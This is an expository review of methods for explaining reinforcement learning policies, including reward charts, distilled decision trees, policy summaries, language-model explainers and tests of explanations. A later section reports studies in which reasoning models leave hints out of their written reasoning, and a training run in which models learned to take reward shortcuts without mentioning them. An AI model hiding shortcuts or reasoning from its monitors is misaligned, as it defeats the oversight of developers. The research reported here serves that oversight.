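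The graphs predicted the agent's actions correctly 86% to 91% of the time in four environments. Zhang and colleagues then tested them on eight people with more than seven years' experience of such games. Each participant answered questions about the agent's next moves, using a local graph for some and SHAP scores with access to earlier positions for others. All eight answers with the graph were correct, compared with four of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues call the test exploratory, and the sample is very small. One question asked how the agent would respond to an enemy that was building heavy units. In a similar position in the paper, the graph links barracks to ranged units and ranged units to fewer enemy heavy units, so it nearly gives the answer.

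These graphs contain no rewards. They show that more ranged units lead to fewer enemy heavies, which an experienced player knows is desirable. Someone new to the game would learn this consequence without learning why it is desirable. Zhang and colleagues state that the graphs describe the policy's behaviour in the recorded games and do not recover its internal reasoning.

### What do the methods require?

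Attribution methods work on almost any finished policy. Most of the methods that state a purpose need more preparation:

| Method | What developers must supply | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Named reward types, before training | The agent's own estimates |
| Belief maps | Access to training | Expectations learned alongside the Q-values |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Training or retraining | The new agent's own estimates |
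| Experiential Explanations | Named reward sources, access to training and a simulator | Separate networks trained on the agent's experience |
| Simulated consequences | A simulator and named outcomes | A simulation |
| Hand-drawn causal graph | The graph and access to training | A model of the game |
| Learned causal graph | Named quantities and recorded games | A statistical model of the recordings |

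Naming reward types is easy for the delivery robot but may be pointless for a chess program that gets a single reward for winning, because each move would have just one bar, repeating its Q-value. Qing and colleagues describe a way to turn such a sparse reward into many smaller ones based on human instructions, but this changes what the agent learns to pursue, just as rewarding captures would change what the chess program pursues.

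The methods' developers think these demands are manageable. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, compared reward bars with saliency maps in a 124-person study. It argues that rewards typically fall into meaningful types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. Septon and colleagues found that splitting the reward did not harm their highway agent, and they suggest asking users which reward types make sense to them. Van der Waa and colleagues, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues, note that a learned model of the environment can replace a simulator. Madumal and colleagues argue that stating the direction of each cause is much easier than modelling an environment, and that the data can reveal mistakes. That seems reasonable for a game with nine quantities, but less so for a car in traffic.

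Many agents also don't choose actions by comparing Q-values. In an actor-critic agent, one network, the actor, picks the action, and another, the critic, estimates the return and is used to train the actor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) extends reward decomposition to a broad class of these agents to help developers. The reward bars then describe the critic's estimates, so they explain what training encouraged the actor to do. They are weaker evidence of why the actor chose a particular action, because it may not have perfectly learned what training encouraged.

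### Does knowing the purpose let a user predict the policy?

The delivery robot's detour is the better choice as long as the chance of a fall exceeds 6%, but that threshold depends on the length of the routes. Suppose building work lengthens the long route from 7 steps to 10. The detour then takes 6 extra steps to avoid an average loss of 5. The long route has an expected return of 0 and the short route 1, so the short route is now better. A user could not work this out from the inputs or the combination rule, since neither includes the length of the route.

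But the robot will still take the long way, because its choice depends only on the stairs and the load, and neither has changed. A colleague who reasons from the purpose will expect it at the wrong door, while one who knows the combination rule will go to the right one. People can use the purpose to predict what a newly trained robot, or one that could measure the routes, would do. They can use it to predict a fixed policy's choices only in situations that the policy learned to handle well and can tell apart.

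The supervisor, by contrast, can overrule the robot, so knowing that it will keep making the detour gives them a reason to step in, and the purpose shows that doing so is worth a point per trip. The reward chart also helps to diagnose the fault. It still shows −7 for the steps on the long route, and anyone who knows about the building work can see that this estimate is out of date. A fresh simulation would show the correct figure, −10, but wouldn't explain the robot's choice.

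An agent's expectations can also be wrong from the start. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent properly and another on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it overestimated how often drawing a card would take its total above 21. A user who knew only that both agents were trying to win would have expected them to play alike, but with the belief map the user could predict the second agent's caution and recognise it as a mistake.

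Even an accurate statement of one decision's purpose leaves out part of the policy's rule for choosing. The reward chart for the loaded robot shows −5 for falls on the short route, but not that the load raises the risk. A visitor who doesn't know this couldn't predict which route the robot would take with nothing to carry. Comparing the chart with one for an empty robot, which would show −0.5 for falls, would reveal the difference. For a policy with more than a few inputs, though, a user would have to compare far too many charts.

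## Can users be shown the rule a policy follows?

Users would not need to compare charts if someone wrote the policy's rule out for them. The delivery robot's rule fits into a decision tree with two questions:

- Are there stairs on the short route?
  - No: take the short route.
  - Yes: is the robot loaded?
    - No: take the short route.
    - Yes: take the long route.

This settles the cases that attribution left open, because the robots all have different trees, even though several of them can have the same attribution scores. The colleague waiting for an empty robot on a floor without stairs answers "no" to the first question and knows which door to go to. The matching robot's tree needs a question about the load on both branches, and it sends an empty robot the long way when there are no stairs. The overcautious robot's tree sends it the long way whenever there are stairs. The graded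 robot sometimes chooses at random, so its tree needs a probability at the end of each branch.

Researchers also write policies as short programs, which can do arithmetic as well as ask questions, and as sets of logical rules.

### Copying a network into a tree

It is hard to train a good tree by trial and error. In Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, an earlier method of this kind scored only 104 out of 200 at balancing a pole on a cart, even after 200,000 practice runs. Bastani and colleagues therefore train a neural network first and then train a tree to imitate it, which is called distillation. Their method, VIPER, works in a loop:

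1. The network plays several games, and the program records each state and the action the network took.
2. The program draws a training set from these records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly, and trains a tree on it.
3. The tree plays the next games. For every state it reaches, the program records what the network would have done there, and adds this to the earlier records.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 (80 rounds for the game Pong) and keeps the best tree.

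The third step matters because the tree makes mistakes that the network wouldn't make. These lead it into unfamiliar states, and it has to learn how to recover. In the second step, the weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network expects from that state and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. A state where one wrong move loses the game therefore counts for much more than a state where all moves are about equally good.

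The weighting makes the trees much smaller. These are the smallest trees that reached each score in Pong, where 0 is a draw on average and 21 is a perfect score:

| Score | VIPER | Older method without Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

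A tree that preserves the score may leave out what a user wants to know. Suppose the delivery robot's four situations are equally common and its tree may contain at most one question. Such a tree can match the robot in at most three situations. A wrong choice loses 2 points for a loaded robot at the stairs, 2.5 points for an empty robot at the stairs and 3 points on a floor without stairs. Leaving out the detour therefore loses the least, so the best small tree is "always take the short route". It agrees with the robot on 75% of trips and loses only half a point per trip on average, but it doesn't help someone who asks why the robot took the detour.

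### How large does a faithful tree have to be?

The size of the tree depends heavily on the task. In one of Bastani and colleagues' tests, a tree with a single question balances a pole perfectly. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, their tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its trees to a size of 1,024, and its half-cheetah tree scored 5,023, while the network it imitated scored 8,898.

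In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) measured how often decision trees chose the same action as the networks controlling a team of five drones. Trees up to 10 questions deep agreed with the networks 91.2% of the time. At a depth of 15, they agreed 97.9% of the time, but each drone's tree contained about 1,800 questions. Increasing the depth to 20 more than doubled the trees' size and raised agreement by only 0.4 percentage points.

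Even at 97.9% agreement, a drone's tree and its network would disagree about four times in a 200-step mission. The disagreements were also concentrated, with 68% occurring when a drone had at least three others within communication range. A user who relied on the tree would therefore be wrong most often in crowded situations, where prediction is presumably most useful.

A tree of this size is too large to serve as a global explanation, but it is still manageable as a local one. To understand a single decision, a reader follows only one branch, which has at most 15 questions. Farooq and Iqbal also suggest that auditors extract the parts of the tree that lead to likely collisions, which have only 8 to 15 nodes.

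The questions also have to be about things people recognise. When the drones' trees could use only the raw sensor readings, they agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time. The other gains came from 50 features Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. By contrast, Qian and colleagues tested people on a tree about "Feature 2", "Feature 4" and "Feature 12", with values such as 6909.615. A reader can follow a tree like that to the right action without learning anything about the game. So a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to understand than a smaller one without them.

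A tree can also perform well for different reasons than the network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that prevents overloads in a simulated power grid into a tree with 100 leaves, or endpoints. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. But the network's choices depended mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree's depended mainly on how the grid was connected. An operator who read the tree to find out why the network had acted would probably identify the wrong inputs. The measure of each input's importance is less reliable when inputs are correlated, as these may well be, but such a large difference is still a reason to doubt the tree as an explanation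 of the network.

### Rules learned from recorded behaviour

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns logical rules from recordings of an agent, without looking inside its network. People first list the facts that the rules may mention. The program then treats each recorded decision as an example of the agent taking one action and not the others in a given situation, and searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. In a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver requested shelves, one learned rule is that a robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

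Veronese and colleagues measure fidelity by the activation rate, which is how often the rules would also have produced a given action when the agent took it. For the full set of warehouse rules, the rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules did not account for most of what the robots did. The rate was much higher for loading a shelf than for moving, probably because robots can reach the same place in many ways. For example, they can turn right by turning left three times.

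The activation rate also doesn't count false alarms. The rule "always take the long route" would score 100% for the delivery robot's detours because it covers all of them, even though it is wrong about every other trip. Veronese and colleagues suggest using the rate to choose which rules to show people, but they have not tested the rules on users. If they run such a test, users should probably also see how often each rule is wrong.

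### The whole rule or only the exceptions?

A long rule is quicker to explain if the user already knows a similar one. Someone familiar with an older robot that always takes the short route needs to hear only that the new one does the same, except when it is carrying a load and the short route has stairs. Miller found that everyday explanations are usually contrastive, so people might find this comparison easier to understand than a complete rule.

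Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with a maze. Participants memorised the policy of an imaginary player called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something is in the way. They then saw trees for other policies and predicted the next move from a marked square. In a complete tree, every branch ended in a move. In a contrastive tree, some branches ended in "same as Alice". Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves and large ones had 9 or 10. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each kind of tree in each combination of sizes:

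| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Complete felt easier |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete was faster and felt easier |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | None |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete was faster |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The contrastive trees were not significantly better on any measure, and they matched the complete trees on both speed and ease only when they were about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may take extra effort, although 98% of participants remembered it correctly when asked.

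They also expect contrastive trees to do better when the complete tree is too large to follow. They did not test this case, which matters most for trained policies because their trees can have hundreds of leaves. The results come from only 51 of the 87 participants, because the other 36 failed the practice questions twice. Even a small tree is apparently not easy for everyone to read, at least without more training.

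### Showing selected moments

Policy summaries show examples of behaviour and leave the viewer to work out the rule. In Amir and Amir (2018), *HIGHLIGHTS*, a program selects short clips from simulations of an agent. It scores the importance of each state by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same quantity VIPER uses as a weight. The program runs 50 simulations and keeps the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 steps. A second version also avoids clips that are too similar.

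Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for different lengths of time and asked 40 people to choose which of two agents should play for them. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, more varied clips helped further when the two agents were hard to tell apart.

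The participants' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In one comparison they chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

A summary of the most important situations can leave out surprising behavior, because the importance score measures only how much a choice matters. For the delivery robot, the score is 3 for both situations without stairs, 2.5 for an empty robot at the stairs and 2 for a loaded one. A summary of the top three would show only trips by the short route and omit the loaded robot's detour at the stairs, so a viewer would reasonably conclude that the robot never makes one.

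Even if the summary included the detour, the viewer would still have to work out whether the stairs, the load or something else in the clip caused it. Amir and Amir point out that the importance scores come from the agent's Q-values, so a badly trained agent may miss the moments people would consider important. Later work, such as *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020), adds saliency maps to the clips.

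### Graphs of safety and teamwork

Other summaries condense many simulations into a graph. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses a box for each group of similar situations, with a description in words, and an arrow for each action, with the probability of moving to the next box. Each box also gives numbers for the reward the agent can expect from its task and its risk of breaking a safety rule. Some agents have a separate safety policy that takes over when the risk is high, and their arrows also show whether an action was a task decision or a safety decision. For the loaded delivery robot at the stairs, the label "safety decision" would give the user part of the purpose as well as part of the rule.

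Shefin and colleagues tested the graphs on 270 people. The agent had to steer past obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced it into harmful actions. Participants said what the agent would do in a risky situation, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely:

| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
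| Graph without the numbers | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL (graph with the numbers) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the benefit came from the graph, and the safety information added little or nothing. The graphs were also not very faithful. They predicted 63% of an ordinary agent's actions, but only 32% to 43% for agents that were under attack or had safety mechanisms. A user could therefore read the graph correctly and still be wrong about what the agent would do next.

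A team of robots is harder to summarise because each one follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) draw a diagram of the tasks a team completes in one run and the robots that did each one. Arrows show the order of the tasks where it is known. For nine robots and seven tasks, the diagram had 8 boxes, compared with 534 in separate flowcharts for each robot. However, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so users see only the most frequent plans.

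In a study with 20 people, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with these summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. They rated the summaries as slightly more complete, but no better in other respects.

Boggess and colleagues also generate answers to three kinds of question: when robots do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do after it. To answer the first, the program finds the shortest logical condition that separates the cases where the robots did the task from the others. It then lists the tasks that *must* come first and, where the recordings don't show the order, those that *may* have to. A separate group of 21 people answered all three kinds of question much more accurately with the generated answers than with a simple combination of explanations for each robot, and rated the generated answers higher on all seven scales.

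The word "may" makes the answers more accurate but not always more useful. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, an answer to a "when" question listed 153 conditions, all qualified with "may".

### Should policies be readable from the start?

A tree that controls an agent directly is an accurate explanation of the agent's policy because the tree is the policy. The power-grid tree is a doubtful explanation of the network it came from, but it would explain its own decisions exactly, and it also performed better than the network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) found that trees with at most 31 questions came close to the reward of the network they imitated. When a tree this small works well enough, there seems to be little reason to make anyone rely on a network.

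People can also check and repair a tree. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A checking program then found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one question at the top of the tree, and the program proved that the new tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. The original network didn't have this particular fault, but they couldn't tell whether it had others. An operator who asks when the policy will fail can get a much more definite answer about such a tree than about the network.

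The main argument against readable policies is that many tasks seem to need a policy too complex for a readable tree. The size-limited half-cheetah tree lost over 40% of the network's score, and the tree that came close to its network's score had nearly 10,000 nodes. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues that distilled trees perform poorly when a tree is a bad fit for the network, and proposes using networks to train a tree directly. This avoids copying a policy that no small tree can express, but it doesn't guarantee that a good small tree exists.

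A readable policy also needs readable inputs. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the pixels on the screen. A delivery robot with a camera would need another network to recognise stairs, and the two-question tree would not explain that network's mistakes. A user could easily understand the robot's choice of route but would not know why it had mistaken a striped carpet for a staircase.

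When a large policy has to remain a network, a small tree can still be useful if users know how often and where it disagrees with the policy. A single figure for agreement isn't enough because it doesn't show where the two disagree, as they did for the drones in crowded areas.

### A known rule with an unknown purpose

Even a perfect decision tree doesn't show what following it achieves. The policies in Narayanan and colleagues' maze were random rules rather than trained policies, so the moves had no purpose, yet participants predicted most of them correctly.

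The power-grid tree first checks which of a substation's connection points a certain piece of equipment is attached to. In about 90% of the recorded cases, the answer is the same and leads directly to one action, reconnecting equipment at one substation. An operator could learn this rule in a minute and predict most of the tree's decisions in stressed conditions, but would not learn which overload the action is meant to prevent or what would happen without it.

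## Can an explanation written in plain language be trusted?

The sentence "It took the long way because it had a load and might have fallen on the stairs" gives the robot's inputs, part of the rule for combining them, and the reason for the detour, in words anyone can understand. But someone who knew nothing about the robot's policy could have written it after watching the robot turn away from the stairs.

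Alabdulkarim and colleagues produced their sentences from fixed templates and based each one on a calculated influence. Other methods use a neural network to generate the wording. The result sounds more natural, but a reader can't tell which parts come from the policy.

### What a person would have said

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained an agent to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They also recorded people thinking aloud while playing, then trained a network of the kind used for translation to turn the agent's situation and action into similar commentary. The commentary was meant to explain the agent's behaviour as if a person had been playing, and people found it more satisfying than other kinds of explanation.

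The follow-up paper, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), calls such a text a rationale, meaning one that sounds like what a person would say in the same situation. It acknowledges that the method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making for speed, and that users who need a deeper explanation may also need other methods.

Only the situation and the action come from the policy; the reasons come from the human players. The delivery robot, the overcautious robot, the matching robot and the graded robot all take the long way when they are carrying a load and come to stairs. A translation network would therefore produce the same sentence for all four, probably something about not wanting to fall. When the matching robot takes the long way with no load and no stairs, the network still has to produce a sentence, which might well give a reason people have for making detours, such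 as wanting exercise.

### Language models as explainers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can write explanations without commentary collected for the purpose. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) used one to summarise an agent's goals and habits from its recorded behaviour, and 75.5% of participants preferred these summaries to ones made of demonstrations. The summaries also largely agreed with experts' own analyses, which is better evidence of accuracy than the participants' preference.

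A language model can also fill gaps in its information with whatever seems sensible. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, measured this in a simulated rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents follow one of several policies. Under the Rescue policy, the engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds any, and under the Search policy, it explores every room first. The method for explaining an action has three steps:

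1. A program trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, using only recorded situations and actions.
2. For the action in question, it extracts the one path through the tree that leads to that action.
3. It gives this path to a language model, along with a description of the task and some examples, and asks for an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies themselves, so they knew the true reason for each action. An expert then graded explanations by the language model GPT-4, 20 for each combination of policy, method and type of situation. The most revealing situations were those in which both policies would take the same action. These are the shares of explanations that identified the right strategy:

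| What GPT-4 received | Rescue policy | Search policy |
|---|---|---|
| Path from the tree | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded situations and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

GPT-4's answers reflected an assumption that an engineer on a rescue mission would go straight for the rubble. This was right for the Rescue policy but wrong every time for the Search policy. Including the path corrected the error because the path contained questions about unexplored rooms and none about rubble. A newer model given only the task and a single ambiguous action would also lack the information to tell which policy the engineer was following.

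Even with the path, the explanations identified the engineer's specific goal in only 35% of the ambiguous Search cases. The path also comes from a surrogate tree, so any mistake in the tree ends up in the text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how the agent actually makes decisions, but argue that they only need to be faithful enough to be useful.

Twenty-nine university students then predicted the agent's next move and marked any false information or faulty reasoning in the explanations. Explanations based on the path raised the odds of a correct prediction about fourfold compared with no explanation. But there was no significant relation between the statements the students marked and the ones that were invented. In interviews, some students said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had liked it anyway, because it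 could have been true of a different policy.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) bases the text on calculations instead of a tree. A language model interprets the user's question, runs a suitable explanation tool, such as one for feature importance or expected rewards, and describes the result beside a chart. Readers can compare the text with the chart. The text still has the tool's limits, so a sentence based on attribution scores can't reliably describe a combination rule.

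### How often are the explainers wrong?

Good writing can mislead people who grade explanations, so *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) instead uses a model checker, a program that takes an exact description of a task, works through every situation that can arise and calculates the probability of an outcome. For the loaded delivery robot at the stairs, it would calculate a 10% chance of a fall on the short route. Gross and Spieker asked language models which action was best or worst, which of two situations was safer and whether the goal was still reachable, and marked the answers automatically.

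One study tested language models on seven small tasks, using questions that were likely to be difficult. Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, got 85% right, Gemma 4 31B got 70%, and the very small Gemma 3 1B got 43%, below the 51% for random guessing. Qwen3.5's score ranged from 59% on a scheduling task to 99% on the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. That puzzle is so well known that the model may have remembered the solution. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, studies how the description of a task, among other things, affects explanations of agents' failures.

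These questions were about the tasks and the best way to do them, not about any particular policy. A model that gets them wrong cannot reliably explain a policy, but it may also answer them all correctly and still be wrong about why a given policy acted as it did. Putting all the relevant facts in the prompt is not enough either. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) did this for a robot with hand-written rules, and the two language models it tested, especially the smaller one, still often named reasons that had not caused the decision.

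An explainer may also justify an agent's mistake. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studied an agent that adjusts electricity generation to German demand. The agent plans with explicit beliefs and is not a reinforcement learning policy, but the explainer's job is the same. Three language models each explained 20 actions in which the agent changed generation in the wrong direction, even though its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better. Between 80% and 95% of the explanations justified the action as if it were right.

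The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which presumes that there was a good reason, and told the model to leave out the mathematics. Raval and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds. They did not try a neutral prompt, and the models were fairly old. But most users would also ask "why did it do that?", which makes the same presumption.

### When the agent writes out its own reasoning

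Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. Such a model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next word or part of a word. It might earn a reward for a correct final answer. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this reasoning looks more promising than asking a second model for an explanation, because the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning can change the answer. However, if the reward depends only on the answer, training does not require the reasoning to mention everything that influenced the answer.

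Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and finding the cases in which the model switches to B. They then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Anthropic, the reasoning mentioned some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

Many users see only the final answer and not the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two and found three models with an extreme difference:

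| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

For these models, a user who read only the answer would almost never learn about the hint. Such percentages also depend on how researchers measure faithfulness. In *Lie to Me*, the overall rate was 69.7% when a language model judged the texts and 82.6% under a method based partly on matching key phrases.

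Reasoning can also contain all the right premises and still not lead to the action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) had language models play poker and write down their estimates and the rule they were applying. In one hand, the model put its chance of winning at 0.42 and restated a rule that called for raising when that chance was above about 0.22. It then decided against raising because the hand had only "marginal strength". Misapplied rules accounted for 33.4% of Claude Haiku's interpretable errors, but only 8.4% of those of DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason. Both models nearly always made the move named in their conclusion, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

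Part of the decision may also be settled before the model starts writing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, recorded before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers' predictions of whether the model would use a hint were as accurate as those of a language model that read the entire reasoning.

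Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links this ability to better pretraining, the first stage of training, and expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. The reasoning that models still write down may be accurate, but users have less reason to assume it is complete.

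### What happens when training rewards or penalises the words?

If a model writes that it is about to cheat, an obvious response is to penalise it for writing so. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which this happened by accident. The penalty was meant for shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly, but it also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

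- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The mechanism probably will carry over, because a model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and the second may be easier to learn.

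Other kinds of training may make the text more faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes changing one factor in a prompt at a time to see whether the decision changes. The model then earns a reward if its explanation mentions the factors that made a difference and leaves out those that did not. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning that is informative about the model's output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Neither reward guarantees a complete explanation. The first covers only the factors that developers thought of changing, and the second can be earned by reasoning that is informative about the output but omits some of what led to it.

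### What should a user check?

One sentence about the delivery robot makes several claims, and each needs a different check:

| Claim | Check it against | Who can do this |
|---|---|---|
| It had a load | The robot or its delivery record | The user |
| The load made a difference | The same trip without a load | The user, if they can repeat the trip |
| A loaded robot might fall there | Records of earlier trips | The building's manager |
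| The policy's estimates included the risk of a fall | Q-values for each type of reward, or a belief map | The developers |

A user who can verify only the first claim may believe the other three too. The second check is the most useful for most people because it turns the explanation into a prediction. If the robot still takes the long way past the stairs when it carries nothing, the load did not determine the route. The user should also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the corridor lights. If the robot takes the short route when they are switched off, the explanation left out a cause.

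The same checks work on a chatbot. A user who asked whether a contract is fair, and said they thought it was, can ask again in a new conversation without giving their opinion. If the answer changes and the original reasoning didn't mention the opinion, that reasoning was probably incomplete. Chatbots' answers often vary by chance, so several repetitions are better than one. Asking the model whether its explanation was honest is a much weaker check, because the reply comes from the same source.

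When a separate language model writes the explanations, a user can test it by asking it to explain an action that the agent did not take. For example, the user could ask why the loaded robot went past the stairs, when it actually took a detour. If the answer is as confident and convincing as the explanation of the detour, the user has little reason to trust either.

Whoever supplies the explanations should run the larger checks. Terra and colleagues convert written explanations into explicit rules that a program can evaluate. A supplier could publish the rules' error rate with the explanations, and say whether the text came from the agent's own estimates, a surrogate or only a description of the task.

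Many people can't repeat the decision. A patient can't try one drug and then another from the same starting point, and CK, the customer in the Austrian credit case, couldn't apply again as somebody with a different income. She had no way to test what the company told her, so the company would have had to show her whether different data would have changed the decision.

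## How can one test whether an explanation works?

A supplier can test an explanation by computer, ask people what they think of it, or give people a task and see whether the explanation helps them. Each kind of test can miss faults that another would find.

Papers name these tests differently. Here, objective measures record what users can do with an explanation, and subjective measures record what they say about it. Qing and colleagues count every test on people as subjective, even one that checks whether users can predict an agent's actions. Two papers that both report "objective" results may therefore have measured different things.

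### Tests without people

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) present automatic tests for feature attribution methods. They trained agents on six games, applied up to seven attribution methods to each, and calculated five scores. Four scores measure faithfulness, and one measures stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

One of the faithfulness scores is AIM, short for accuracy on important features masked. The program replaces the features that the explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, such as zero, and runs the policy again. AIM is the share of decisions that stay the same. A low share is good, because hiding the features that matter should change the action. The program does this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and combines the results into one number.

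Suppose the delivery robot is at the stairs with a load. A correct explanation ranks the stairs and the load above the battery charge and the colour of the floor. The robot takes the short route if either or both of the top two inputs are set to zero, so the explanation scores well. But the matching robot goes back to the long route when both are set to zero, because zero means "no stairs" and "no load", and it takes the long route in that situation too. AIM would therefore give a correct explanation of the matching robot a lower score. The supposedly neutral value describes another situation, and the policy may respond to it in any way.

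The stability score is relative input stability, or RIS:

RIS = the largest value, over nearby inputs, of (relative change in the explanation ÷ relative change in the input)

If the battery charge goes from 50% to 51%, the input has changed by 2%. If the score for the stairs then drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the explanation has changed by 25%, and the ratio is 12.5. Lower values mean more stable explanations. However, an explanation that always gives the same scores has an RIS of 0, whatever the policy does, and a faithful explanation should sometimes change abruptly, for instance when a slightly heavier load makes the robot switch routes.

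The faithfulness scores can also contradict one another. TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the policy and calculates Shapley values for the trees. On a pole-balancing task, it had the best AIM of the seven methods but came second to last on PGI, which measures how much the policy's output changes when a little random noise is added to the important features. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that the noise introduces. It may also be that removing a feature affects the output a lot even though changing it slightly has little effect, in which case neither score is wrong.

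### What people say

Many researchers use the questionnaires by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). For the satisfaction scale, users rate on five points how far they agree with seven statements, which cover, for example, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed, complete and useful for their goals. A separate trust scale has eight statements about whether the system is, for example, predictable, reliable and efficient. Researchers can also judge an explanation's quality in advance with a yes-or-no checklist, which people other than the system's creators should fill in.

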